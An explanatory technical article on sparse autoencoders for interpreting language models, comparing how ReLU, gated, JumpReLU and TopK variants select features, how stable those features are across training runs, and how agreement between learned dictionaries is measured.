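# Stability of sparse autoencoder features across TopK, JumpReLU and gated architectures, and its effect on explanations

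## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what would make its features stable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers mostly train SAEs on language models, for use in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. They hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of tennis. But two SAEs trained on the same activity can learn different features. Feature stability is how similar the features of such SAEs are, and it matters because people base explanations of the model on whichever SAE they happen to have.

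### Why not read the neurons directly?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, this vector has 768 entries. The simplest way to interpret the vector would be to take one entry (one neuron), collect the texts on which it is large, and look for what those texts have in common.

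Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the explanation that most SAE work starts from. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts have to overlap. This is called superposition, and it can work if the concepts are rare. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a minimal case in which two concepts share a single number. The first concept adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. This fails only when both concepts are present and cancel, which happens with probability p² if each occurs independently with probability p.

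Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are stored along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions still do not overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Whether or not superposition is the cause, it makes sense to search for directions in the whole activation vector, and an SAE is a tool for doing so.

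### The equations

Let h be an activation vector with d entries, and let the SAE have F features, with F usually several times larger than d. In notation close to that of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the SAE computes:

a = W_enc h + b_enc

z = σ(a)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives each feature an encoder score, which is a measure of how well h lines up with that feature's encoder vector (one row of W_enc), plus a bias. The activation rule σ then turns the F scores into F coefficients z, most of them exactly zero. A feature with a nonzero coefficient is active. The third line is the decoder. It multiplies each active feature's decoder vector (one column of W_dec) by its coefficient, then adds the results and a constant b_dec to produce the reconstruction ĥ. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary.

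A feature is a learned unit with an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it. A concept is a property of the input that the feature may represent. Papers use these terms differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) calls the learned unit a "latent" and reserves "feature" for the concept.

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over many activation vectors:

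loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, S(z) is a penalty that grows with the activity in z, often the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs replace this penalty with a constraint. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest scores for each token and set the rest to zero. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent, so what they represent is a by-product of reconstructing h under the sparsity penalty or constraint.

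A toy case with d = 2 and F = 3 shows the arithmetic. Suppose feature 1 stands for "blue", feature 2 for "square" and feature 3 for "blue square", with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder vectors be the same three, the encoder biases −1.5, −1.7 and 0, and b_dec = (0.1, 0). For h = (1.3, 1.5) the encoder scores are:

- feature 1: 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2
- feature 2: 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2
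- feature 3: 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98

ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, which gives z = (0, 0, 1.98). The reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0) = (1.288, 1.584), and the squared error is 0.0072. With λ = 0.01, the L1 penalty adds 0.0198, for a total loss of 0.027.

The same decoder could also reconstruct h without error by using "blue" at 1.2 and "square" at 1.5. The sparsity penalty is then 0.01 × 2.7 = 0.027, which equals the total loss with the single combined feature. For the same activation vector, a slightly larger λ favours the combined feature and a slightly smaller λ favours the pair. The features in use therefore depend partly on λ, which the researcher sets.

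### How researchers describe an SAE

Almost every comparison of SAEs involves width, the number of features F, and L0, the average number of features active per token. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues have a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 64, so on average about 0.4% of the features are active per token.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation vector. Explained variance rises with width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. The squared error fell from 2.72 at a width of 768 to 1.14 at a width of 98,304, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. However, high explained variance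 doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering decoder vectors densely through the space, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Dead features are features that have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, while 7% were dead with countermeasures in an SAE of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. Because width is chosen before training and many features can be dead, it is a poor guide to how much an SAE has learned, and an even worse estimate of how many concepts the model represents.

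### Differences that do not count

Before asking whether two SAEs agree, one has to set aside two ways in which their weights can differ while nothing of substance does.

The features of an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. If you permute the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way, the new SAE computes the same function with the same features. Two training runs will almost never put their features in the same order, even if they find identical ones, so comparing feature 500 of one SAE with feature 500 of the other is meaningless. A comparison must first pair the features by similarity.

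The other is scale. In a ReLU SAE, one can divide a feature's encoder vector and bias by 10 and multiply its decoder vector by 10 without changing the reconstruction. In the toy case, the third decoder vector would become (6, 8) and its coefficient 0.198. Under an L1 penalty, this would reduce the penalty for that feature from 0.0198 to 0.00198 with no gain in sparsity, so training could keep shrinking coefficients and lengthening decoder vectors indefinitely. The usual remedy, as Leask and colleagues and Barez and colleagues describe it, is to fix the length of every decoder vector at one. This prevents rescaling, so decoder vectors can differ only in direction.

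In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) define two dictionaries A and A′ as equivalent if A′ = APD, where P is a matrix that reorders the columns and D is a diagonal matrix that rescales them. Pairs of trained SAEs never meet this definition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come.

### Four meanings of "stable"

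The word covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

- The same features return under a new seed. The model, the data, the architecture and the settings all stay fixed, and only the number that determines the random initial weights changes.
- The same features return under a new architecture, for example when a TopK SAE replaces a ReLU SAE.
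- The same features return under new training data or a new width.
- The same conclusions return, whether or not the features do.

Most stability experiments test whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose found that two such SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B shared only 30% of their features, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also studies stability across seeds. These results are the baseline for other comparisons. If two TopK SAEs with different seeds already disagree on half their features, a similar disagreement between a TopK and a ReLU SAE may have nothing to do with the architecture. Barez and colleagues warn that few published comparisons of SAE variants account rigorously for the effect of the seed.

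Researchers have paid less attention to data and width. In the largest test, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*) trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE of width 4,096 had a close match in each of five larger SAEs, with widths up to 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance. These figures are encouraging, but they do not transfer directly to most seed experiments, which use token-by-token activations rather than text embeddings.

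SAEs with different dictionaries of features can support the same conclusion about a model. If one SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square" and another has a single feature for "blue square", both could lead a researcher to say, correctly, that the model has registered a blue square. However, Song and colleagues caution that even highly consistent dictionaries can yield explanations that sound plausible but misdescribe the model.

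Researchers normally rely on one SAE when they label a feature "legal citations" or draw a circuit of features influencing one another (called an attribution graph in recent work). If a second training run produces no such feature, the label or the circuit may be an artefact of the first run. Song and colleagues note that the same worry applies to steering a model by amplifying a feature and to reusing published SAEs in later projects.

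### One true list, or one useful description?

How much instability matters depends on what one thinks an SAE is for. On the more ambitious view, a model has a definite list of basic features, and a good enough SAE would find it. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones). Paulo and Belrose say this view appeals to people because of safety, since someone with the complete list might be able to check that a model will never lie.

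Peng and colleagues give the best current argument that a list of this kind could exist. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, that the directions do not overlap too much, and that the inputs cover a rich enough range of feature combinations. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input, and an exact dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them for some input. Any exact dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary up to reordering. Real SAEs are never exact, but a further theorem shows that a dictionary that is too small, but close to the best possible for its size, still recovers the most common features, and that the recovered set grows with width. These theorems do not prove that the assumptions hold for a real model, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge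 that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against them.

Leask and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by experiment. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that many improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information. For instance, an SAE of width 1,536 had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart at width 768. They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large SAE to see whether its features broke down further. Many did, so the large SAE's features were not all atomic. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into science, famous people, Germany and a few others.

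The theory of Peng and colleagues also predicts that small SAEs miss features, so the dispute is over atomicity, which neither side has settled. The second-level SAE captured only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, and Shi and colleagues object that it decomposed weights without testing whether the model itself treats Einstein as a compound. Peng and colleagues found that a general feature (text beginning with "a") deteriorated as width grew, then recovered at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. This suggests that some of the splitting in earlier work came from too tight a limit on activity, as in the toy case, where a small change in λ determines whether the SAE learns "blue square" or its parts.

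The more modest view is that an SAE's features can be useful without forming a canonical list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that they are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present them as one valid approximation among several. On this view, it is acceptable for a feature to disappear under a new seed, provided that the new SAE leads to the same conclusions. It remains a problem for anyone who hopes to find the canonical list, because a list that changes with the seed is not unique.

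## How do ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders choose their active features?

SAE architectures differ mainly in the activation rule σ, and the decoder works the same way in all of them. One set of five encoder scores is enough to show the differences:

a = (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1, −0.2)

The four rules in the title all make feature 1 active and leave feature 5 inactive. They disagree about the three in between.

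### ReLU and the L1 penalty

z_i = max(a_i, 0)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The example gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1, 0), so four features are active. The L1 penalty creates sparsity during training by pushing scores down until most of them are negative.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficients as well as their number, so it also makes the coefficients of active features too small, an effect called shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the simplest case, an SAE with one feature whose correct coefficient is 1. If the SAE learns a coefficient z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the SAE learns a coefficient of 1/2, even though z = 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. The effect is also large in real models. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from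 Google, the reconstructions of a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 10 needed scaling up by 29% to fit best. A gated SAE with a similar L0 needed almost no correction.

Even without the penalty, ReLU would have another problem, because the cutoff that determines whether a feature is active is also the point from which its coefficient is measured. Suppose that the component of h along a feature's encoder vector averages 2 when the concept is present (standard deviation 0.5) and 0 when it is absent (standard deviation 1). With a cutoff at 0, the feature is active on half of the tokens that lack the concept. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduces this to 16%, but the coefficient is then only the distance above 1. Doubling the coefficient restores the average of 2 but also doubles the variation, so components of 1.5 and 2.5 give coefficients of 1 and 3.

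### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE computes two scores for each feature, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its coefficient:

g = W_gate (h − b_dec) + b_gate

m = W_mag (h − b_dec) + b_mag

z_i = max(m_i, 0) if g_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

Two separate encoder matrices would add many parameters, so each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(r_i). The two rows have the same direction but can differ in length, and each matrix has its own bias. This adds only two parameters per feature to a ReLU SAE, r_i and the second bias.

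Training the gate takes some care. The decision g_i > 0 is a step, and a step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error cannot train the gate directly. The loss therefore has three terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ max(g_i, 0) + ‖h − ĥ_frozen(max(g, 0))‖²

The L1 penalty applies to the gate scores, not to the coefficients. The last term measures how well the positive gate scores alone would reconstruct h, which trains the gate to open for features that improve reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate scores do not affect the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors let this term update the decoder, reconstruction got worse. Giving the gate and the magnitude path fully separate weights was also slightly worse than sharing them.

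Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked whether gated SAEs do better only because they avoid shrinkage. They took a trained ReLU SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement. They infer that gated SAEs also learn better directions. If so, changing the rule for choosing active features changes the dictionary as well as the sizes of the coefficients.

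### JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own learned threshold θ_i. Let H be the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones:

z_i = a_i H(a_i − θ_i)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ H(a_i − θ_i)

JumpReLU sets a score below the feature's threshold θ_i to zero and passes a score above it through at full size. With θ_i = 0.3 for every feature, the example scores become (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0, 0). The penalty counts active features (an L0 penalty) instead of adding up their coefficients, so it does not cause shrinkage.

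The difficulty is again the gradient. Moving θ_i very slightly changes nothing on almost every token, because the score stays on the same side of the threshold. But the average loss over all tokens does change, since a few tokens have scores right at the threshold. Its derivative is

d(average loss)/dθ_i = (E[I_i | a_i = θ_i] − λ) p_i(θ_i)

I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (h − ĥ)

where d_i is the feature's decoder vector and p_i(θ_i) is the density of its encoder scores at the threshold. The expected value of I_i is the extra reconstruction error from switching the feature off on a token where it is only just active. λ is the penalty saved by doing so. Training lowers the threshold when the error is larger than λ and raises it when the error is smaller, so the threshold settles where they balance.

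Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this derivative from a batch using straight-through estimators, which replace a missing derivative with a substitute during training. For tokens whose score lies within ε/2 of the threshold, they set the derivative of the step to −1/ε and the derivative of the coefficient to −θ_i/ε, and they set both to zero for all other tokens. They prove that averaging these substitutes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true derivative. The estimate is noisy if ε is too small and biased if it is too large. They used ε = 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

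The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights, decoder weights and biases receive gradients from the reconstruction error alone.

### When a gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE

A gated encoder with shared directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU encoder. For one feature, set b_dec to zero and write ρ for exp(r), so that

g = w · h + b_gate

m = ρ (w · h) + b_mag

The gate is open when w · h > −b_gate. Multiplying by ρ, which is positive, and adding b_mag turns this condition into m > b_mag − ρ b_gate. The feature is therefore active when m exceeds a fixed threshold:

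θ = b_mag − ρ b_gate

With ρ = 2, b_gate = −0.2 and b_mag = −0.1, the threshold is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. If m = 0.45, then w · h = 0.275 and g = 0.075, so the gate is open and the coefficient is 0.45. If m = 0.1, then w · h = 0.1 and g = −0.1, so the gate is closed. A JumpReLU feature with θ = 0.3 gives the same results. (If the formula gives a negative θ, the feature behaves like an ordinary ReLU feature, because the magnitude path removes negative values anyway.)

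The equivalence applies to trained encoders, but the two architectures are trained differently. In a gated SAE, the L1 penalty acts on the gate scores and so affects the encoder directions, which the magnitude path shares. In a JumpReLU SAE, the sparsity penalty does not act on those directions. Gated training also needs the extra reconstruction term and, in its original form, periodically reinitialised dead features, while JumpReLU training does neither. Two SAEs from the same family of functions can therefore end up with different dictionaries, so results for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

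### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

TopK is older than the current interest in language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the k highest activities in the hidden layer of an autoencoder for images. Gao and colleagues brought the rule to language models:

z_i = max(a_i, 0) if a_i is among the k largest scores, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

With k = 2, the example gives (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Some versions apply ReLU before selecting the top k. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does this and also adds sparsity penalties to the scores before the selection. Applying ReLU after the selection gives the same result, and ReLU rarely matters in either position because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

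The second term in the loss deals with dead features. A feature that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot recover. Let e = h − ĥ be the error left by the active features. The SAE uses the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512, to form a reconstruction ê of that error. This gives the dead features a gradient towards reconstructing what the active features miss. The term's weight α is usually 1/32, so it has little effect on the rest of training.

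A fixed k is crude, since some tokens presumably need more features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest scores across its n tokens. Suppose k = 2 and the example token shares a batch with one other token, whose scores are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0). The four largest scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, so the example token has three active features and the other token has one. If the other token's scores were (1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0), the example token would keep only feature 1.

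The explanation of a token should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a single threshold for all features. This threshold is the smallest positive coefficient in a batch, averaged over many batches. For the two toy batches, it would be (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. With this change, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, although its features competed to be active during training. On GPT-2 small, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

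The 2024 papers presented each new rule as an improvement in reconstruction at a given L0. Gated SAEs beat ReLU, TopK roughly matched or beat gated, and JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B. BatchTopK then beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, with mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B. These rankings matter little here, because a small difference in error is poor evidence about whether two SAEs learned the same features. The comparisons also depend on matching L0, which is easy for TopK and BatchTopK but requires searching over λ for the other rules. Bussmann and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons with JumpReLU for using SAEs with quite different L0.

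### The same scores under every rule

| Rule | Setting | Coefficients | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| ReLU, all biases lowered by 0.2 | none | (0.7, 0.3, 0.25, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| JumpReLU, or gated with shared directions | θ = 0.3 for all features | (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| JumpReLU, or gated with shared directions | θ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.3) | (0.9, 0, 0.45, 0.1, 0) | 1, 3, 4 |
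| TopK | k = 2 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2 |
| BatchTopK in use | θ = 0.55 | (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

For the gated rows, the scores are the magnitudes m. In the fourth row, separate thresholds allow feature 4 to be active with a score of 0.1 while feature 2 is inactive with a score of 0.5. TopK could never produce this set, because it always selects the features with the highest scores.

If the score of feature 3 rises from 0.45 to 0.52 and the other scores stay the same, only the coefficient of feature 3 changes under ReLU or JumpReLU. Under TopK with k = 2, feature 3 becomes active and feature 2 switches off, even though feature 2's score is still 0.5.

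Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call rules like ReLU absolute and rules like TopK relative. Whether a feature is active depends only on its own score under an absolute rule, but also on the other features' scores under a relative one. Gao and colleagues note that, without an encoder bias, TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes on every token so that exactly k features pass.

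The difference affects a feature's margin, which is how far its score must move before the feature switches on or off. Feature 2 has a margin of 0.5 under ReLU and 0.2 under JumpReLU with θ = 0.3. Under TopK with k = 2, its margin is only 0.05, the distance to feature 3's score, and a change in feature 3's score can close that gap. This matters for attribution graphs, where an intervention can push features across the TopK cutoff.

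Competition of this kind also occurs in real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues studied a feature for tokens with an "s" near the start, in a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The feature was inactive on 682 tokens beginning with "s", and on 306 of these a feature for "st" was active instead. In TopK SAEs, the more general feature usually still had a positive score on such tokens, but other features outranked it. Someone who looked only at the active features would conclude that the SAE had not detected the "s".

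### Two ways to derive the rules

The rules look like engineering choices, but each one is also the solution of a small optimisation problem. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start from sparse coding, the older problem of finding the best sparse coefficients for a given dictionary D:

minimise over z: ½‖h − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

Here R is a penalty on the coefficients. A standard method, proximal gradient descent, alternates between a gradient step on the error and a correction for the penalty. The correction is called the proximal operator, and it returns the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), where u is the result of the gradient step. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first gradient step gives Dᵀ(h − b). If one replaces Dᵀ with a learned matrix and −Dᵀb with a learned bias, this becomes the vector of encoder scores a. The activation rule is then the proximal operator,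 and its form depends on R:

- If R is the sum of the coefficients, the operator returns max(a_i − λ, 0), which is a shifted ReLU. With λ = 0.2 this gives the second row of the table.
- If R is the number of nonzero coefficients, keeping a score costs λ and dropping it costs ½a_i². The operator keeps scores above √(2λ), which is a JumpReLU. With λ = 0.045 the threshold is 0.3, as in the third row.
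- If R forbids more than k nonzero coefficients and costs nothing otherwise, the operator is TopK.

Coefficients also cannot be negative in any of the three versions. Zhu and colleagues argue that this forces an SAE to use two features for a concept with two opposite directions, such as male and female. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign. In the example with k = 4, AbsTopK would keep −0.2 instead of the 0.1 that TopK would keep. In their experiments, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. An AbsTopK dictionary could therefore have one feature where a TopK dictionary has two, even when both represent the same concept.

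The derivation explains the form of each rule better than it explains what a trained SAE contains. One proximal step would solve the sparse coding problem exactly if the decoder vectors were all perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Zhu and colleagues accept that the single step is an approximation and rely on the learned encoder to reduce the error.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rules as projections, meaning that the coefficients are the point in an allowed set closest to the encoder scores. For ReLU, the allowed set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k nonzero entries. The paper treats JumpReLU as the sum of two projections, a shifted ReLU and a step of height θ. The step projects onto the corners of a cube.

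The two accounts agree on TopK, because a penalty that only forbids certain vectors has a projection as its proximal operator. Hindupur and colleagues also ask which inputs can activate a feature. For ReLU and JumpReLU, these inputs form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of gated SAEs with shared directions, given the equivalence above. For TopK, the region is more complicated. With five features and k = 2, features 1 and 2 are the active pair when each of them outscores each of the other three, which gives six inequalities. Without encoder biases, these inequalities define a pyramid-shaped region with its tip at the origin, or at the point the encoder subtracts from its input. The full region for feature 1 is the union of such pyramids, one for each active set that includes it.

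Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each rule suits a particular arrangement of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK requires concepts to differ in angle and have about the same number of dimensions, because it allows the same number of active features, k, for every token.

### Which concepts each rule found

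To test the claim about boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre. Each cluster stands for a concept. A flat boundary can separate an outer cluster from all the others, but not an inner one. They trained SAEs with 128 features and scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of points activating the feature that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the feature).

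ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but stayed at or below 0.5 on an inner one. This is plausible because a half-space aimed straight at an inner cluster also includes its two outer neighbours, whose centres lie farther in that direction (3 × cos 60° = 1.5, compared with 1 for the inner cluster). Recall is then 1 and precision 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. TopK features did about equally well on both clusters, but not very well on either, although the best one captured the outer cluster fairly cleanly. SpaDE, a rule that Hindupur and colleagues based on distances instead of directions, reached an F1 of 1 on both. All four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, so the error was a poor guide to which concepts were missing.

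The test is hard to extend to language models, especially for TopK. The smallest k tested was 4, and two features are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane. At high k, the TopK SAE more or less did this, using two features as axes for all the data.

Their other synthetic test is more convincing. It uses five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which have the same total variance but span 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the larger clusters and passed 80% on nearly all of them. However, when these SAEs had many active features, the same features were often active on several clusters.

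Some of these results also held in trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well, and the best ReLU and JumpReLU features for different parts of speech appeared at different levels of sparsity. For an image model, F1 also varied between image classes. All these tests use mutually exclusive concepts, so each point belongs to only one cluster and each word to only one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for language, where a token can be French, capitalised and part of a name at the same time.

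Zhang and colleagues found that a concept may be present in the dictionary even if no single feature captures it. They built a similar cluster surrounded by neighbours and checked which points activated several features at once. For ReLU, F1 rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven, because each feature's boundary excluded different neighbours. For TopK, it rose from 0.441 with one feature to 0.958 with three. They also tested 15 real concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings for reviews). For 13 of these, the best ReLU result required several features together. For 12 of the 15, the best result from either ReLU or TopK came from a single TopK feature.

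A single TopK feature can match a concept that would take several ReLU features, partly because competing features help determine which inputs activate it. Pairing the features of a ReLU and a TopK dictionary one to one may make such a concept look absent from the ReLU dictionary when it is spread over several features.

### Why the same activations yield different dictionaries

The rule for choosing active features also affects the dictionary during training. The gradient of the squared error with respect to decoder vector d_i is −2z_i(h − ĥ), so a token updates only the decoder vectors of its active features, in proportion to their coefficients. With the example scores, one token updates four decoder vectors under ReLU, three under JumpReLU with θ = 0.3 and two under TopK with k = 2. The auxiliary term in TopK adds small updates for dead features. After a billion tokens, the amount Bussmann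 and colleagues used to train each SAE, features under different rules have been trained on quite different sets of examples.

Minimising the different losses can also select different features for the same input. In the earlier toy case, an SAE could reconstruct a blue square with one combined feature (coefficient 1.98, error 0.0072) or with separate features for "blue" and "square" (coefficients 1.2 and 1.5, no error). With λ = 0.009 and an L1 penalty, the total loss is 0.0072 + 0.0178 = 0.025 for the combined feature and 0.0243 for the pair, so the pair is better. With an L0 penalty, the loss is 0.0072 + 0.009 = 0.0162 for the combined feature and 0.018 for the pair, so the combined feature is better. TopK with k = 1 can use only one feature, and with k = 2 it can use the pair without a penalty. Using a different λ for each penalty could make both select the same features for this input,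 but not for all inputs, because doubling h − b_dec doubles the L1 penalty and leaves the L0 penalty unchanged.

Gao and colleagues found direct evidence that a dictionary adapts to the selection rule it is trained with. They trained TopK SAEs with one value of k and then used them with others. Reconstruction improved slightly just above the training value, then got much worse as k increased further, even though the SAE could use more features. They describe this as overfitting to k. Adding one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k during training removed the problem but slightly increased the error at the original k.

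In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than the gated SAEs did, and these features tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they are active so often that they will appear in many explanations. A gated encoder can compute the same functions as a JumpReLU encoder, so the training loss, and not just the activation rule, probably accounts for part of the difference.

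## How is agreement between two dictionaries measured?

Almost every measure of agreement starts from the cosine between two decoder vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The measures differ in how they pair features from the two dictionaries and in how they use the cosines. They can give different results for the same two dictionaries, so a figure such as "30% shared" means little unless the measure is specified.

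### Pairing features by direction

Take two dictionaries with three features each, all in one plane. The decoder vectors of A point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and those of B at 10, 50 and 140 degrees. Their cosines are:

| | B at 10° | B at 50° | B at 140° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0° | 0.985 | 0.643 | −0.766 |
| A at 45° | 0.819 | 0.996 | −0.087 |
| A at 90° | 0.174 | 0.766 | 0.643 |

Mean maximum cosine similarity is the average of the largest value in each row, here (0.985 + 0.996 + 0.766)/3 = 0.916. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits the measure to Sharkey and colleagues, who defined it in 2022 for comparing a learned dictionary with a known true one. A language model's true dictionary is unknown, so researchers compare two learned dictionaries instead. The result depends on which dictionary comes first. Averaging the largest value in each column gives 0.875,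 because B's third feature has no close match in A. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the results from both directions.

A threshold, usually 0.7, gives a count of shared features instead of an average. Under many-to-one matching, a feature of A counts as shared if its similarity to any feature of B reaches the threshold. All three features of A pass. But the features at 45 and 90 degrees both have B's feature at 50 degrees as their best match, and no feature of A has B's feature at 140 degrees as its best match.

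One-to-one matching prevents two features from being matched to the same feature in the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total cosine, which here pairs 0 with 10, 45 with 50 and 90 with 140 degrees. The last pair has a cosine of 0.643, so only 2 of the 3 features count as shared.

The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues uses a one-to-one pairing too, but averages the cosines instead of counting them:

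PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) max_π Σ |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. In the example it is (0.985 + 0.996 + 0.643)/3, or about 0.875. Despite the name, the formula does not use correlations between activations.

Taking the absolute value of the cosine ignores sign flips, which make no difference in some older methods. They matter in an SAE with nonnegative coefficients, because features with opposite decoder vectors push the activation vector in opposite directions. The absolute value does not affect the PW-MCC here, but it could affect a count of features above a threshold. B's feature at 140 degrees has a cosine of −0.766 with A's feature at 0 degrees, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold if the count used absolute values.

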